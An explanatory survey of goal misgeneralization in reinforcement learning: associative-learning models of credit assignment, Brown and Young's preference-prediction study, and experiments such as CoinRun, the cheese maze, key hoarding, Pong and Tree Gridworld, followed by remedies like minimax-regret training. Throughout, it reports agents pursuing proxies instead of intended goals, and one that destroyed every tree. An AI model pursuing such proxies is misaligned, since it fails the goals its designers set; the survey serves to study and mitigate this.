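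| Trial | Prediction before the trial | Error | Coin weight after | Wall weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.196 | 0.588 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each trial removes 40 per cent of the remaining error. The coin's weight therefore approaches 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the wall's approaches 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With these weights the prediction is exactly right, so learning stops. If the designer then puts the coin at one end and a bare wall at the other, an agent that heads for the higher value will go to the wall.

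Adding trials that show the coin and the wall separately can reverse this. Suppose training now cycles through three trials: a coin away from the wall with a reward of 1, a wall without a coin with a reward of 0, and the two together with a reward of 1. In the first cycle, the predicted reward for the coin alone is 0.25 and the actual reward is 1, so the coin's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.75 to 0.325. The predicted reward for the wall alone is 0.75 and the actual reward is 0, so the wall's weight falls by 0.3 × 0.75 to 0.525. The trial with both then raises the weights to 0.34 for the coin and 0.57 for the wall.

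| Cycles completed | Coin weight | Wall weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The coin's weight moves towards 1 and the wall's towards 0, the only values that predict all three kinds of trial correctly. In this small model, either of the new kinds would eventually be enough without the other. For example, if the wall alone never brings reward, its weight must end at 0, so the coin's weight must reach 1 to predict the reward when both are present.

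### Overshadowing and blocking in animals

Psychologists arrived at this calculation while studying Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue such as a light or a tone predicts an outcome such as food. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, in the notation of *How common is a common error term*, gives the change in a cue's strength V on each trial as:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

α is the cue's learning rate, β is the outcome's learning rate, λ is the amount of conditioning the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. In the corridor, αβ is the feature's learning rate, λ is the reward of 1, and ΣV is the prediction. All the cues share one error, so they compete for credit.

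One result of the competition is overshadowing, in which the more noticeable of two cues gains most of the strength, as in the corridor's split of 0.25 and 0.75. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in one season, a distinctive smell. The squirrel notices the smell more easily and learns to follow it. When the season ends, it fails to recognise the tree by its shape. In the model, a cue's salience is how fast it gains strength, so according to *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy*, the more salient cue is ahead when performance peaks and learning stops.

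Blocking depends on the order of learning. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* describes an experiment in which a learner first receives cue A with a reward until it strongly associates the two. It then receives A together with a new cue B, followed by the same reward. The learner associates B only weakly with the reward, although the reward follows B every time. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* explains that A already predicts the reward, so there is little prediction error to drive learning about B.

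The corridor robot would show the same effect if it had first trained in a corridor where it got the reward at the bare wall. Suppose the wall's weight has reached 0.9 when the designer adds the coin. The remaining error is 0.1, and at the same learning rates a quarter of it goes to the coin's weight. The weights settle at 0.025 for the coin and 0.975 for the wall. If the wall's weight has already reached 1, there is no error left and the coin's weight stays at 0, however many coins the robot collects.

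### Why some coincidences fade

A shared error also removes the weight of most features that coincide with the reward by chance. Suppose a scratch on the floor is visible in a random half of the trials and has a learning rate of 0.1. If it is visible in the first rewarded trial, it gains a weight of 0.1, just as the coin does. But the reward also arrives in trials without the scratch, where only the coin and the wall can predict it.

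Once the weights of the coin and the wall add up to 0.95, the agent predicts a reward of 1.05 on a trial with the scratch. The reward is only 1, so the error is −0.05 and the scratch loses weight, even though a reward followed it. Over many trials its weight goes to 0. Animals' associations can also weaken on rewarded trials. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment by Rescorla in which two cues that each already predicted a reward were presented together, followed by a reward of the usual size. The response to each cue weakened because the two together had led the animals to expect a larger reward.

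Without a critic, policy-gradient updates lack this competition within a single trial, but they average over episodes. If success is independent of the scratch, the scratch will be present in about half the successes. Chance typically shifts that share by 5 percentage points after 100 successes and by 0.5 after 10,000. The wall is present in every success.

The averaging also depends on the agent continuing to visit the informative cases. Suppose the designer varies the coin's position, placing it three squares to the left of the robot in one episode out of a hundred. If the policy already steps right with probability 0.99 everywhere, the robot walks straight to such a coin with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Overall, this happens about once in 100 million episodes.

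In nearly all the other episodes of this kind, the robot ends at the wall with no reward. Plain REINFORCE learns nothing from these failures, because a return of 0 makes the update 0. With a critic that predicted a value near 1, the error is close to −1, and the update makes the actor less likely to step right in that situation. But the robot still has to try stepping left to learn that this is better.

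### Skinner's pigeons and their critics

The psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described a case in which repeating a behaviour appeared to keep it accidentally rewarded. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

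Skinner argued that the bird becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when the food appears. If the next food comes soon enough, it will probably coincide with the same behaviour, which strengthens the habit further. One bird learned to hop from side to side. After Skinner turned the clock off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out. When he later extinguished the hopping again and restarted the clock, the bird began to walk about the cage instead.

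Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. They fed four pigeons regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds. The birds developed various activities soon after each feeding, such as turning in quarter circles or flapping their wings. They also developed what Staddon and Simmelhag call a terminal response, which started later in the interval and continued until the food came.

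For most of the birds, the terminal response did not develop as Skinner's account predicts. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mainly kept their heads in the food opening, and this was also the behaviour that most often coincided with food. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but pecking at the wall abruptly replaced it. One bird that had never pecked in its first seven sessions switched to pecking in its eighth. After a bird began pecking, its terminal response did not change again.

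Food makes pigeons peck, so Staddon and Simmelhag considered a rival explanation called stimulus substitution, in which a signal for food comes to produce the same response as food. Here the signal would be the time since the last feeding. They concluded that this explanation fits most but not all of their cases. One bird's terminal response was to keep its head in the food opening until the schedule changed. Other researchers had also trained pigeons to peck to reduce electric shocks, even though shocks do not obviously make pigeons peck.

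Timberlake and Lucas (1985) challenged both accounts in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*. They gave four pigeons food every 15 seconds, and within the first two sessions all four behaved almost identically, stepping, bobbing their heads and bumping their breasts along the wall that held the food hopper. Accidental pairings should have produced different habits in different birds, and stimulus substitution should have produced pecking, but none of the birds pecked at the wall. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food and the surroundings bring out parts of the pigeon's natural feeding behaviour.

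Skinner stood by his account. In excerpts from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he says he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that the rituals were unpredictable. But the detailed records support his critics on how the behaviour develops. They show that the timing of the food helps shape what a pigeon does, and that much of the behaviour comes from its existing tendencies rather than a chance pairing.

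Skinner's explanation fits REINFORCE better than it fits the pigeons, because REINFORCE's update strengthens whatever came before the reward. Suppose a program steps right with probability p and left otherwise, and receives a reward of 1 either way. Each step right raises the total z by α(1 − p), and each step left lowers it by αp. The expected change is p · α(1 − p) − (1 − p) · αp = 0, so the rule favours neither action on average.

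Individual runs still drift, and most updates become tiny once p is close to 0 or 1. A run that has drifted to choosing "right" nearly every time can therefore keep doing so for a long time, even though the habit brings no extra reward. A critic stops the drift once it has learned to predict the reward of 1, because the error is then 0 for both actions.

### Which feature tends to win

A feature gets more credit if the learner picks it up quickly, if it was there first, or if it is visible more often. The effect of visibility can be extreme. Suppose the coin and the wall both have a learning rate of 0.1. The robot touches the coin and earns a reward of 1 in every trial, but the image shows the coin clearly in only half of them. In the other half, the whole prediction of the reward has to come from the wall, so the wall's weight goes to 1 and the coin's ends at 0.

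Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features, because the network's inductive biases favour its features, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often on the way to the goal. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found that an agent with limited experience or computation often earns more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy. Learning the proxy may therefore help such an agent at first, even if the proxy later fails.

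The informal post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that training is more likely to find simple goals because they constrain fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce them. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, and a gradual search is more likely to reach the surface. The post reports no experiment. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions.

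A network's early learning can by itself determine which feature it relies on. In gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues analysed in 2021, easily learned features dominate the network's updates and suppress the learning of other useful features. For example, in the two-weight policy from the start of this section, if the coin's learning rate is 0.1 and the wall's is 0.3, the wall's weight is always three times the coin's. When the robot steps right with probability 0.99 in training, the weights are about 1.15 for the coin and 3.45 for the wall.

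The factor (1 − p) is now 0.01, so another rewarded step right adds only 0.001 to the coin's weight. The weight has almost stopped growing, although the coin still predicts the reward perfectly. If the designer then puts the coin on the left and leaves the wall on the right, z is 3.45 − 1.15 = 2.30, and the robot steps away from the coin with probability 0.91. If the coin had been the only feature, its weight would have had to reach 4.60 for the robot to step right with the same probability of 0.99 in training.

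### Predicting preferences from training history

If the outcome depends on salience and order, what an agent will pursue should be predictable from its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents in 8-by-8 grid mazes, with a new layout in every episode. The agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and −0.1 for any other step, with a limit of 200 steps per episode.

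The goal was always an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black goals, for a total of 108 agents. They trained another 190 with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward, in some of the mazes. All 298 agents used the same convolutional network, a common design for processing images, and the same actor–critic method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

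Brown and Young then tested each agent on every possible pair of 24 objects, whose features included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as goals. Each agent played 100 episodes in each of the 276 resulting environments, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. To test whether they did, Brown and Young scored each object separately for each agent using the Elo system, which ranks chess players. The difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent will choose one over the other. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agents preferred the higher-scoring object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. The preferences were therefore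 mostly consistent, but this figure does not measure how well training history predicts them, because each agent's scores came from its own choices.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. One trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

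Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and its preference for the new feature grew much less than usual. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

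When an agent starts on a new goal, its reward usually drops and then recovers. Brown and Young found that the reward sometimes did not drop when the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Such an agent could collect its rewards without learning the new feature, which resembles blocking.

### The latent policy gradient

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young replace each agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, a list w that changes during a simulated version of training. They describe an object by a list φ that has a 1 for each of the object's features and a 0 for the rest. A matrix S, which they call the saliency matrix, determines how strongly each feature affects learning and how far learning about one feature spills over to another. The value of the goal object is:

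v = φ · Sw

The probability that the agent reaches the goal, rather than nothing, is P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training increases the objective:

J = P + τ h(P)

Here h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is the entropy, which is highest when P is 0.5. The number τ sets how much uncertainty remains after training. The direction in which w changes is the gradient:

∇J = (1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ

The last part, Sᵀφ, distributes credit among the features of the goal according to their salience. The part 1 − τv works like a prediction error, because it shrinks to 0 as the goal's value v approaches 1/τ. If the goal had a value v₀ and the list was w₀ when the stage began, the list at the end of the stage is:

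w = w₀ + ((1/τ − v₀) / |Sᵀφ|²) · Sᵀφ

Each stage moves w by the shortest route to the plane where the current goal has a value of 1/τ. The move leaves the rest of w unchanged, so old preferences survive. If the new goal already has some value, w moves less and the goal's new features gain less weight.

The values below come from applying this formula to a red diamond and a red cross, using the fitted saliency matrix. They assume that w starts at 0 and that every stage runs until it converges. They are in units of 1/τ, so the values for the two features of the most recent goal add up to 1.

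| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

When the agent trains only on the red cross, the cross gets two-thirds of the credit, much as the wall gets three-quarters in the corridor. If the agent trains on the red diamond first, the cross ends with only a quarter. The diamond keeps nearly all its value through the second stage because the agent never encounters a diamond without a reward. In the version of the formula for mazes with a distractor, the update also reduces the value of the distractor's features. This has the same effect as showing the corridor robot a wall without a coin.

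Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers, made up of S, τ and a starting value for w, to all 298 agents. They measured prediction error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when predicted and observed probabilities match. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a guess that all outcomes are equally likely. The best possible score for any model that sums separate feature values was 0.125. When they held out a quarter of the training histories, the error on the held-out agents was 0.153, so the model had not simply memorised the agents it was fitted to.

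The model also correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of cases, or 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young removed the option of reaching neither object. These accuracies are for agents whose choices helped to fit the model. In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The error rose to 0.185, still far below the 0.378 for equal guesses.

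A version of the model that used only the last stage of training did much worse on the full data, with an error of 0.204, which supports the claim that earlier goals matter. But a version that used all the stages without their order had an error of 0.153, almost the same as the full model's. Order matters in particular cases, such as the red diamond and red cross, but it explains little of the overall variation in what the agents preferred.

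The study used one network design, one learning method and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Their formula also treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, so it could not describe an agent that wanted red crosses but disliked other red objects and other crosses. They say that much longer training might weaken the effects of salience and earlier goals, but they did not test this.

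### Colour or shape

The preference for shape appears to contradict an earlier result by Langosco and colleagues. In a setting they call Maze II, an agent trained on a yellow line chose the yellow gem over the red line 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. This figure comes from 102 trials and excludes mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated what this preference depends on. They first found that the comparison was uneven. The software shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made line objects disappear about half the time but gems only about 20 per cent of the time. The gem and the line were also slightly different shades of yellow.

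They built a simpler maze without these differences, trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. The first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility could not fully explain the preference. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most of these also preferred the gem, but several navigated well and had no preference.

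When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. This seems to result from how computers encode colour. The network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either grid, and the training rewards don't favour either.

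On a black background, a pure red line does not show up in the green grid, but a yellow gem does. An agent that relies on the green grid will therefore appear to choose by colour between them. A green line and a yellow gem both show up in that grid, and the agent may choose the line when offered those two. An observer could then conclude that the same agent prefers shape.

To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. But their preference between the lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in their preference between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red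 line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

The results of Langosco and colleagues and of Brown and Young can therefore both be correct for the agents tested. Brown and Young mostly used colours that each appear in a single grid, while yellow appears in two, and their network was different from the one in Maze II. Even in their mazes, whether colour or shape had more influence depended on the objects, since red had more influence than the diamond but less than the cross. No experiment has yet changed the colours, shapes and networks one at a time to measure how much each contributes.

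Chance during training also affects which preferences an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed, and found one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably have missed that behaviour, and retraining the unusual agent from a different seed would probably have removed it.

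## Experiments on agents that pursue the wrong thing

Researchers have reproduced the failure seen in the corridor in video games and mazes, using neural networks that learn from images. The first demonstrations date from 2019 to 2022. Later teams repeated several of them with other learning methods, extended the tests to classic Atari games and tried remedies.

### CoinRun and the invisible coin

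In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin. The test levels had new layouts, so the agents could not have crossed them by repeating memorised moves.

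An agent that ignores the coin will still run into some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end during training. The coin may therefore have influenced the agents' paths somewhat.

Two later tests found little sign of such an influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using a different learning method and a network with memory. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by accident. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues compared a trained agent with a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The program got the coin in 55.50 per cent of the test levels and the trained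 agent in 59.13 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay on the ground behind it.

### The cheese maze

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure with a place instead of a direction. Their agent was a mouse in a maze that received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they later placed the cheese randomly, the mouse still went to the corner.

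They then weakened the correlation by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. With any region larger than 1, a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would sometimes miss the cheese and lose reward. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn to rely on a proxy even when the proxy doesn't perfectly predict the reward in training.

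Langosco and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising. One possible explanation is that the agents learned a mixture, such as "go to the top right, then look for the cheese". This mixture earns the full reward whenever the cheese is near the corner, so training does little to remove the first half.

### Keys and chests

In the maze with keys and chests, the agent took detours to collect keys it could never use. This delayed its rewards and so lowered its discounted return.

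The game displays the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. An agent that sought keys only to open chests would have no reason to do this, because it already had the keys shown. The behaviour is consistent with the agent having learned to pursue anything that looks like a key.

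Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this partly because keys were a denser target than chests.

### Separating "go right" from "go to the wall"

The first CoinRun tests could not show whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going right in all of them, which is strong evidence that it had not learned to go to the wall.

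The agent's critic had learned something different from its actor. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent into places where the estimate was lower.

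The actor and critic could disagree because the critic influences the actor only during training. In the training levels, moving right always brought the agent closer to the wall, so the critic's estimates favoured moving right at every step. The agent never got past the wall, so it had no experience in which moving right lowered the estimate. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore learn a proxy even from a critic with correct values.

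The wall test rules out one description but does not prove the other. The agent would also pass through the wall if its goal were to reach the far edge of the map, or if it just had a habit of pressing "right" in unfamiliar surroundings. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour. For their purposes, they only needed to show that a plausible proxy existed.

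### Following another player

The CoinRun and maze agents could not tell during a test that they were failing, because their only input was the image. Shah and colleagues note that the agent that followed an "anti-expert" round the coloured spheres, by contrast, had observations that included its past rewards. It could in principle have noticed the penalties, left the anti-expert and searched for the right order, but it kept following.

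The agent's training suggests why. Its expert partner could disappear partway through each training episode, and the agent then had to remember the order. While the partner was present, it was always right, so the agent never had to learn that a penalty could be a reason to stop following. The agent was also trained to predict where its partner was. This may have made the partner an especially easy feature to learn from, although Shah and colleagues did not test that.

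This agent is also unusual because another team built it to study how agents learn from one another, not to produce a failure. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so those examples show that it can happen but give little information about how often it does.

Agents show a similar dependence on another player in the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In 2024, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues found that trained agents relied on the opponent's position, and that their play got worse when the opponent was hidden or behaved differently.

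In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a version of Pong that tests whether an agent relies on a spurious correlation. They overwrite a value in the game's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so the change should not hinder a player who watches the ball.

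Pong also shows the limits of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The Pong agent was using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, but an observer could easily conclude from these maps that it was tracking the ball, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Researchers discovered the agent's actual method only by changing the game. The agent had learned an unreliable way of finding the ball, but it may still have been trying to return it, whereas the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal.

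### Scoreboards and backgrounds

Some of the earliest evidence comes from agents that relied on irrelevant parts of the screen. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with rewards for moving forward. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, as well as background objects such as clouds. The timer and background both correlate with reward, because the timer advances and the background scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards.

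Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard. It still reached the training target of 5,000 points, so the scoreboard alone contained enough information to do well on the training levels. They also trained agents on the normal image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, which removed only one of the misleading cues, and tested them on 11 new levels. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are modest but larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 40.

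Observational overfitting is the name Song and colleagues give to learning from features of the observation that have nothing to do with how the environment works. They describe the observation in a level θ as:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the underlying state of the game. The function f produces the parts of the image that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the parts that depend on the level, such as the background, and h combines the two into one image.

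"Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" studies this in a simple control problem with a linear policy, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there is only one training level, the policy can calculate the right action from f(s) alone, from g_θ(s) alone, or from a combination in which a share α of the action comes from f(s) and 1 − α from g_θ(s). Every value of α gives identical behaviour in that level. In a new level g_θ is different, so the part of the action that depends on it is wrong.

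For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, cannot remove the part that depends on g_θ. In simulations of the full problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though the extra layers did not let it represent any new functions. This shows that inductive bias can affect which of several equally good solutions an agent learns.

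### Atari games made easier

If a change to a game also makes it harder, a fall in an agent's performance is ambiguous. Blüml and colleagues therefore tested agents mainly on simplified games. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, and in one variation nothing can hurt her.

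To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a different maze.

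The trained agents mostly performed worse on the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations, and the other standard methods lost more. These agents learn from raw pixels, but Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour. Most gameplay changes affected these agents, but colour changes barely did. The best of them chose actions with decision trees and lost less than 30 per cent of its performance on 9 of the 15 variations.

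Blüml and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts and learn misaligned policies. The evidence for shortcuts is good, because a player that had learned what matters in Freeway should cross more easily when the cars stop. The evidence about goals is weaker, because an agent could score badly either by competently pursuing something else or by becoming incompetent in the changed game (capability misgeneralization). The comparison with people is uneven, since a person can adapt over 15 minutes of play while the agents had no further training.

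One of their observations does concern goals, since agents in Kangaroo put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. But the game awards points for punching enemies, so this case looks more like reward misspecification, as in CoastRunners.

### An agent that changes its own environment

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the conditions after training. Shah and colleagues also describe a case where the agent itself changed the conditions as it became more skilled. In their Tree Gridworld, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. There can be up to ten trees, and new ones appear faster when more are standing. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test and no way to restart the environment.

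At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees and chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and the number of standing trees settled at around six to nine.

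This agent never stopped learning, and further learning corrected its mistake. The correction depended on a very small chance that trees would reappear on bare ground. When Shah and colleagues set that chance to zero, the agent destroyed all the trees and could never recover.

### More varied training

The most direct remedy is more varied training, such as placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere, so the training did not have to cover every possible position.

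Other tasks need more variation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three mazes with an adjustable share of "distinguishing" levels, where pursuing the proxy loses reward. They varied this share from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed before the agents pursued the intended goal.

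| Task | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Reach cheese that is usually on a dish | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Open chests, usually with 3 keys and 10 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares, so the threshold for CoinRun is unknown. Much longer training helped only slightly in the task with the dish.

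Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with this remedy is anticipating which kind of variation matters, because designers often miss it even in simple image classification.

### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that searches for distinguishing levels automatically. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. Ordinary training optimises the agent's average return over a fixed mixture of levels. In minimax-regret training, a hypothetical adversary chooses the mixture that makes the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent is trained to keep that worst-case regret small.

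The corridor shows why this could help. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand wall in 99 per cent of training episodes and to the robot's left in the other 1 per cent. If each coin is worth 1 and there is no discounting, a robot that always walks to the right-hand wall has an average return of 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible could therefore produce this robot.

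An adversary would choose only the episodes with the coin on the left, where the robot's regret is 1. A robot that follows the coin has a regret of 0 in every episode. If training reduces the worst-case regret to 0.02 or less, the robot must collect the coin in at least 98 per cent of episodes, whatever the mixture of coin positions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both points. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once a policy's return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some policy is good enough for ordinary training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. The proof shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. By contrast, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will achieve a return within ε of the best possible in deployment,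 provided the deployment levels come from the set available to the adversary.

Practical methods can only approximate this. Robust prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. Both require the best possible return in each level, which they can estimate from the highest return the agent has achieved there. In these small mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could also calculate it exactly, which is rarely possible in practice.

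The methods usually found rare distinguishing levels and trained on them more often. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. When there were none, it could still succeed, but only if its edits could create some.

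In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own record. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. ACCEL therefore underestimated the best possible return, and the agent's poor performance appeared close to it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent in the distinguishing levels, for example in a simulator, and that the reward is correct there. The designer does not need to know in advance what the proxy is, which is the main advantage over adding variation by hand. But the method cannot help with proxies that no available level separates from the goal, such as the recorded reward.

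### Keeping several reward hypotheses

An agent can keep several explanations of its rewards and look for situations where they conflict. Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to CoinRun with their ACE algorithm. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps.

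The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training to produce its two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. The prudent version of the agent maximised the average of the two. The other version trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the reward function that a person had picked.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
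|---|---|
| Random program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.70% |

In the level where the standard agent jumped against the wall, the ACE agent turned round and collected the coin. This is stronger evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, because a higher score could also come from avoiding more monsters. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the results do not show how many of these failures were deaths. The standard agent had no practice in the new levels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hypotheses.

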